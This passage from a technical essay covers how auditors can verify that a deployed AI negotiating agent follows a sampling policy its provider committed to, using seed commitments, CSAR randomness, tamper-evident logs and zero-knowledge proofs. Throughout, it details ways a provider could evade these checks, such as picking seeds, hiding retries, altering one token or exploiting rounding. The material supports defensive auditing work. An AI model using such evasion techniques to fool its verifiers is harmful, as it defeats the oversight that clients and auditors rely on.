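Kimi also publishes reference scores for its own service, such as 98.4% on AIME 2025, averaged over 32 attempts per problem. The full evaluation took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

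These benchmarks measure quality, so a vendor that fails one has a problem worth fixing, whatever the cause. Passing is weaker evidence about the policy, because a vendor that used a top-p of 0.85 without disclosing it might still match every reference score.

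## What must be committed

Every test of an agent's outputs compares them with a policy that the provider stated beforehand. If the provider doesn't specify a setting, outputs that fit any policy the statement allows will pass. Suppose a provider commits to the negotiating agent's weights, prompt and temperature but doesn't mention best-of-n sampling. With a scorer that prefers refusals, the agent refuses 10% of offers when n is 1 and 34% when n is 4, and both rates are consistent with the commitment.

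What the provider must commit to depends on how the verifier will check the agent. A replay check, which replays outputs with their recorded seeds, requires the provider to commit to more than a distribution check, which compares the frequencies of actions with those of the stated policy.

### Two criteria

For a distribution check, the provider must commit to everything that changes the probabilities of the agent's final outputs, and may leave out the rest. Exact speculative decoding does not change these probabilities, so a test on outputs is equally likely to raise a false alarm, or to catch a different policy, with or without it. The provider can therefore change draft models or turn speculation off without amending the commitment.

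The commitment must say that any acceleration has to be exact, because a relaxed acceptance rule would change the refusal rate. It must also say that every setting it doesn't list is off. Otherwise, a provider could add a logit bias without breaking the commitment.

For a replay check, the provider must also commit to every detail of how a seed determines a token. This includes the order in which the sampler lists candidate tokens, since reversing it changes most of the agent's answers under inverse-transform sampling. The provider and verifier must also agree on which random number to use for each token. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, do this by hashing the seed together with the token's position.

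Karvonen and colleagues note that a sampler's core is usually only a few dozen lines of code, but that a provider with its own sampler needs its own verification program. They recommend that providers of open models adopt a common sampler, such as vLLM's.

The commitment should also include the tolerance for rounding, since either side could otherwise change it after seeing the scores. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the verifier set the tolerance by making a small deliberate change to a reference implementation, such as storing the cache in 8 bits, and accepting divergence of that size.

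| Setting | Distribution check | Replay check |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, number format, tokenizer | commit | commit |
| Prompt, template, reasoning effort | commit | commit, and keep the hidden reasoning |
| Logit bias, repetition penalties | commit | commit |
| Temperature, or the rule or network that sets it | commit | commit |
| Top-k, top-p, min-p | commit | commit |
| Order of these steps | commit | commit |
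| Schema, mask compiler, any repair method | commit | commit |
| Length and time limits, stop rules, parser, fallback action | commit | commit |
| Best-of-n: n, scorer, tie rule | commit | commit, with a seed for each candidate |
| Retry rule | commit | commit, with the attempt number |
| Relaxed speculative decoding | commit, with the draft model | commit, with the draft model |
| Exact speculative decoding | leave out | commit; the draft model too, unless the output is the same for every draft model |
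| Drawing algorithm, token order | leave out | commit |
| Random generator and its numbering | leave out if the numbers are fresh | commit |
| Seed | leave out if the provider can't select it | commit |
| Watermark key | commit if reused | commit |
| GPU type, batch size | limit the effect on probabilities | commit to a tolerance |

The entry for the seed depends on the provider choosing the seed before looking at the outputs. Choosing it afterward changes the distribution, even if every other line of the commitment is true.

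### When to reveal the seed

A verifier can't replay an output without its seed, but a seed that becomes public too early makes the agent predictable. Suppose the agent uses inverse-transform sampling in the order accept, counter, refuse, and a counterpart knows the agent's upcoming random numbers. The agent normally accepts a terrible offer 5% of the time. The counterpart can send harmless offers until the next number is below 0.05, which happens about once in 20 numbers, and then send the terrible offer, which the agent is certain to accept.

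If the provider chooses the seed after the offer arrives, it can try seeds until it gets an answer it likes. If the agent refuses one time in ten, finding a refusal takes ten seeds on average, and a replay with the chosen seed will match perfectly. Publishing the hash of one long-lived seed in advance only partly solves this, because revealing the seed for an audit also reveals every random number the agent has yet to use.

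Backes, Druschel and colleagues, in *CSAR* (2009), faced the same dilemma with computers in a network that audit one another. Each computer kept a log, and an auditor replayed the log on a reference copy of the software. That worked only if the software made no random choices or disclosed its seed. Letting a computer pick a new seed after each audit would have let a dishonest one pick a favourable seed. CSAR stands for "cryptographically strong, accountable randomness", and it offers four guarantees:

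- The numbers are as good as truly random ones, even for the computer that generates them, which can't build a hidden pattern into them.
- The computer can prove that each number follows from the agreed seed.
- Someone who has seen all the past numbers and their proofs still can't predict the next one.
- A computer can't influence its own numbers by choosing a convenient seed, even if other participants are dishonest.

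The seed comes from a joint coin toss. Each participant picks a random value and sends its hash. Once everyone has signed the list of hashes, they reveal the values and combine them bitwise. The result is random if at least one participant is honest, since the hashes prevent anyone from changing a value after seeing the others.

The rest of CSAR relies on a calculation that is easy in one direction and hard in the other. The provider (to use the terms of this case) picks two large secret primes and publishes their product n. Anyone can cube a number and take the remainder after division by n. As far as anyone knows, undoing this for a large n requires the secret primes. The provider starts from a value s₀ derived from the coin toss and repeatedly takes cube roots in this arithmetic, so that

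sᵢ³ mod n = sᵢ₋₁

The i-th random number is a hash of the provider's name, the index i and sᵢ. To prove that it used the right number, the provider reveals sᵢ. The verifier cubes it, checks that the result is sᵢ₋₁, and recomputes the hash. Predicting the next number would require another cube root, which only the provider can compute.

With n = 55 and s₀ = 2, for example, the next values are 18, 17 and 8. 18 follows 2 because 18³ is 5,832, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 55. The chain returns to 2 after 8, but the random numbers still don't repeat, because each hash includes the index i. Real moduli are hundreds of digits long.

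A provider could cheat by choosing an n for which some values have several cube roots, then picking whichever root gave the better draw. To rule this out, the provider publishes the cube roots of a few values that the hash function selects. At regular intervals, CSAR also hashes the chain value before taking the cube root, a step the security proof requires. The proof assumes that cube roots are hard to compute without the primes and that the hash function behaves like a random function.

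Backes and colleagues needed about 1,200 microseconds per random number when they computed each cube root separately, on a server with a 2.5 GHz processor and with an n of 1,024 bits. They cut this to 19 microseconds by computing the last value in a block of 100 first and cubing backwards to get the others. Verification took 6.1 microseconds. In a test with a web server that charged customers by random sampling, CSAR added 4.2% to the data that auditors received. A provider today would need a longer n, which makes generation and verification slower. But one number per request is enough, because an ordinary generator can expand it into the numbers for all the tokens.

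CSAR doesn't stop a dishonest provider from computing its own future numbers. Backes and colleagues describe how a provider could exploit this if it expanded each CSAR number with an ordinary generator and moved to a new CSAR number only after an audit. The provider could look at the next draw and, if it disliked the result, delay the decision until after the audit. They warn that this matters most when a single draw decides something important, such as whether a payment is made.

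### Binding seeds to requests and attempts

To prevent such delays, the provider can number each request as it arrives and tie the CSAR number to it. The seed could be a hash of five items:

seed = H(CSAR number, request number, offer, client's nonce, attempt number)

A nonce is a random value used only once. The client chooses this one, so the provider can't work out the draw until the client reveals the nonce. The provider should therefore confirm the offer and its request number before it receives the nonce. Otherwise, if two offers arrived at the same time, it could compute the answers under both possible numberings and keep the numbering it preferred.

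This protects the client, but not necessarily an outside auditor. Backes and colleagues considered mixing incoming messages into the random numbers but rejected the idea, because two dishonest parties can choose their messages to steer the result. A provider that secretly controlled some of its clients could similarly choose their nonces to fill its record with favourable decisions. A new coin toss with independent participants for every draw would prevent this, but it would require several extra messages each time.

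Committing to the attempt number helps a verifier detect when a provider has rerun the agent and kept the output it prefers, which an ordinary replay misses. Suppose the agent accepts on the first attempt, counters on the second and refuses on the third, and the provider wants the refusal. If the provider returns the refusal as attempt 1, the replay produces an acceptance and reveals the mismatch. If it labels the refusal as attempt 3, it has to explain why it discarded the first two. The commitment should list the valid reasons for discarding an attempt, such as a server failure before the first token. For an agent that openly uses best-of-4, the verifier regenerates all four candidates and applies the scorer. This takes much less compute if the provider has stored the rejected candidates, because the verifier can then check each one in a single pass.

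Counting attempts is useful even if nobody can check why they were made. If 1% of requests had more than one attempt, retries changed the overall frequency of any action by at most one percentage point. But the provider could have retried only its most valuable decisions, so the verifier should also check which requests were retried.

These numbers must go in a log that the provider can't rewrite without detection. *Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues) describes one in which each entry has a sequence number and a hash that depends on all earlier entries. Every outgoing message carries a signed summary of the log so far. If the provider later removes or alters an entry, the summaries that clients have kept no longer match the log. Clients also have to compare summaries with one another, because a provider might keep separate logs for different clients.

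### FlashProve-Next

The fullest worked example of such a commitment is *FlashProve-Next*, which Song released in November 2026. It is for models with secret weights, where an outside verifier can't replay anything. The provider publishes one value, the model ID, that commits it to a configuration with 14 parts:

- the weights, their number formats and the graph of operations that the model performs;
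- the tokenizer, the preprocessing, the templates that turn a request into text, and any hidden text that the provider inserts;
- the sampling rule and the secret key that generates its random numbers;
- the compiler that turns a schema into masks, and the stop rules;
- the cost assigned to each operation, the rounding tolerances and the list of supported features.

The provider supplies a zero-knowledge proof for each response it proves, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. The statement includes the model ID, the request, the response and a nonce from each side. Hidden prompts and reasoning-effort instructions stay secret, but the proof covers the text they produce, so the provider can't quietly insert an instruction to think less.

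Temperature and top-p values alone are not enough for a replay, which also requires the exact sampling rule. After applying temperature and top-p, the rule divides the vocabulary into buckets of 32 consecutive tokens. It picks a bucket with Gumbel noise, then a token within that bucket by inverse transform. If accept and counter share a bucket and refuse is in another, the agent picks the shared bucket with probability 0.9 and then accept with probability 2/3, which gives the usual 0.6. The buckets leave the distribution unchanged, apart from tiny integer-arithmetic errors, but they determine which token a given key produces. The rule has no top-k step, so a model whose recommended settings include top-k 20 would follow a different policy under this rule.

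Some checks allow no tolerance. The proof checks that the schema's mask allows each token at its position. An empty response is valid only if the length limit left no room for a token, a filter blocked the request under a public policy code, or the client cancelled. Without this rule, a provider could discard answers it disliked and return nothing.

Exact speculative decoding in its usual form is not valid under *FlashProve-Next*. The provider must use a version like that of Daliri and colleagues, in which the draft model does not influence the output. Buckets make this slower because drafted tokens match less often. In a simulation with random scores, a drafted token matched 74% of the time with buckets of 32 and 85% without buckets.

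The provider knows the key, and because of rounding it can pick either of two nearly tied tokens and still pass. By Song's formula, if refuse is in its own bucket, a refusal would be valid in at most about 10.1% of decisions when the engine computes its final scores in 32 bits, but in up to 17% with 16 bits. *FlashProve-Next* therefore requires 32 bits.

The default thresholds leave a much larger gap. The proof checks a random sample of operations and tokens, and it guarantees only that less than half of the computation and less than half of the tokens break the rules. Song chose these values to catch providers that cut costs on a large scale, for example by running a cheaper model, but an agent's decision can depend on a single token. In a 200-token answer, the provider could replace the token that means "accept" with one that means "refuse" and generate the rest correctly from there, breaking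 the rules on only 0.5% of the tokens.

The standard proof samples 105 tokens, which would miss the changed token 59% of the time, and the provider can keep making new proofs until one misses it. In a second mode, someone else chooses the sample after the provider has fixed its record of the computation. The provider then gets only one try, but the sample has just 51 tokens and would miss the change about 77% of the time. Lowering both thresholds from 50% to 10% raises the standard sample from 315 checks to 2,073 and makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work. For agents, always checking the tokens that specify the action would be more effective.

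*FlashProve-Next* also doesn't constrain retries. The server picks a fresh nonce for each attempt, and Song explicitly excludes the case where a provider tries several nonces until it likes the answer. The design has no global counter because clients could use one to learn how many requests other customers were sending. An attempt number that restarts at 1 for each request wouldn't reveal this. The configuration also has no field for the number of candidates or the scorer, so it doesn't describe a best-of-n agent.

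The first version does not support log-probabilities or sampling parameters chosen by the caller. The proof system rejects requests for either under a public rule. A provider that already fixes temperature and top-p for all its callers loses nothing by this.

Proving a response still takes far longer than generating it. In the first prototype, a response from a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 3.8 seconds to generate and 3,878 seconds to prove. A newer version, using a larger GPU and the smaller sample, took 570 seconds to prove a response that took 5.5 seconds to generate. Verification took about 11 seconds on an ordinary processor. Song suggests proving a random 1% of responses, so that proving would use roughly as much compute as serving.

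### A record for the negotiating agent

The one-token negotiating agent needs a much shorter record. Assume that it answers with one of the labels A, C and R, for accept, counter and refuse, and that the model still gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for an ordinary offer. Before the first offer arrives, the provider publishes a salted hash of this file:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | hash of the weights; 16-bit weights, 32-bit final scores; tokenizer revision |
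| Context | hash of the system prompt and template; reasoning off |
| Format | labels A, C and R only; version of the mask compiler |
| Score changes | no bias, no penalties |
| Sampling | temperature 1, no truncation |
| Length | one token |
| Selection | one candidate |
| Retries | one, only after a server failure; if it also fails, no action |
| Acceleration | none |
| Draw | inverse transform in the order A, C, R |
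| Randomness | CSAR modulus and starting value; the seed formula above; the function that turns a seed into a number |
| Tolerance | either neighbouring answer is valid if the draw is within 0.001 of a boundary |
| Anything else | off |

For a distribution check, the provider could omit the draw and the tolerance, and would only need to say that any acceleration is exact. It would still have to show that it couldn't select its seeds.

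When the 17th offer arrives, the provider logs the request number, the offer, the client's nonce, the attempt number, the CSAR value and the answer. Suppose the attempt number is 1 and the answer is R. The verifier opens the commitment and checks that the file matches the hash. It cubes the 17th CSAR value and checks that the result equals the 16th value, or the hash of the 16th value if the 17th starts a block. It then computes the seed, which gives a draw of 0.93, and runs the model on the logged context, which gives boundaries at 0.6 and 0.9. Since 0.93 is above 0.9, the agent should have refused, and it did.

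If the provider had secretly used temperature 0.5, the boundaries would have been 0.78 and 0.98. The same draw would have produced a counteroffer, and the verifier would have seen the mismatch. The tolerance covers a band 0.002 wide around each of the two boundaries, so the provider can choose between two answers in 0.4% of decisions.

### Secrecy, flexibility and cost

A provider whose prompts and settings are trade secrets can publish a salted hash of them, which hides them from the public, and reveal the originals to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. The random draws are also sensitive because they can reveal the agent's probabilities. A counterpart who sees the agent refuse on a draw of 0.93 learns that the boundary for refusals is at most about 0.93. From 860 answers alone, the counterpart could estimate the refusal rate to within about two percentage points. With the draws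 as well, it could narrow the boundary down to a range of about a quarter of a percentage point. A provider that wants to protect its probabilities should therefore show the draws only to the auditor.

Hiding the draws from the auditor as well is harder. Backes, Fiore and Mohammadi (2013), in *Privacy-Preserving Accountable Computation*, point out that replay logs expose private data. They prove that CSAR's strongest guarantee, numbers that look random even to the party holding the seed, is impossible without treating a hash function as perfectly random. They also knew of no such hash function that worked efficiently with zero-knowledge proofs. Their scheme guarantees only that the numbers look random to everyone who doesn't know the seed. This keeps a counterpart from predicting the agent, but keeping the provider from planning around its own draws still requires the client's nonce or something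 like it.

A second objection is that operators need to adjust settings. The commitment can contain a range instead of a single value, but a range makes checks weaker. If the provider commits only to a temperature between 0.9 and 1.1, any refusal rate from 8.5% to 11.3% is consistent with the commitment. The problem is worse if the provider can choose the temperature after it knows the random draw. A draw of 0.89 gives a counteroffer at temperature 0.9 and a refusal at temperature 1.1, and the provider could change the answer by choosing the temperature in about 7.5% of decisions.

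A committed rule avoids this. The file might specify temperature 0.7 for offers above a certain price and 1 for the rest, or contain the weights of a small network that computes the temperature from the context. The verifier can then calculate the one permitted value for each request. If a caller or operator has to choose freely, the provider can log the choice before it receives the client's nonce. The choice then becomes another input to the policy, and the log shows its value for every decision. Prompt changes can be logged the same way, with a new numbered version that applies only to later requests. In *FlashProve-Next*, a new hidden prompt does not change the commitment to the weights, but the current prototype has to redo a setup proof that takes about an hour for its smallest model.

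The overhead depends mostly on whether the verifier can have the weights. If it can, the provider only needs to keep a log, and the verifier processes finished text at three to five times the throughput of generation, according to Karvonen and colleagues. Haeberlen and colleagues logged and replayed an entire computer game this way. Their system could detect all 26 real cheats they had collected. The frame rate fell by 14%, and the log grew by 148 megabytes per hour.

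Checking a random sample further reduces the auditor's work. Rinberg and colleagues stress that the provider must not be able to predict which outputs will be checked, or it could misbehave only in the others. If a provider serves a cheaper model for 1,000 responses and an auditor checks a random 1% of all responses, the chance that none of the 1,000 is checked is about 1 in 23,000. But a provider that tampers with a single important decision has a 99% chance of avoiding a check, so the parties should agree in advance that the auditor will check every decision above a certain value.
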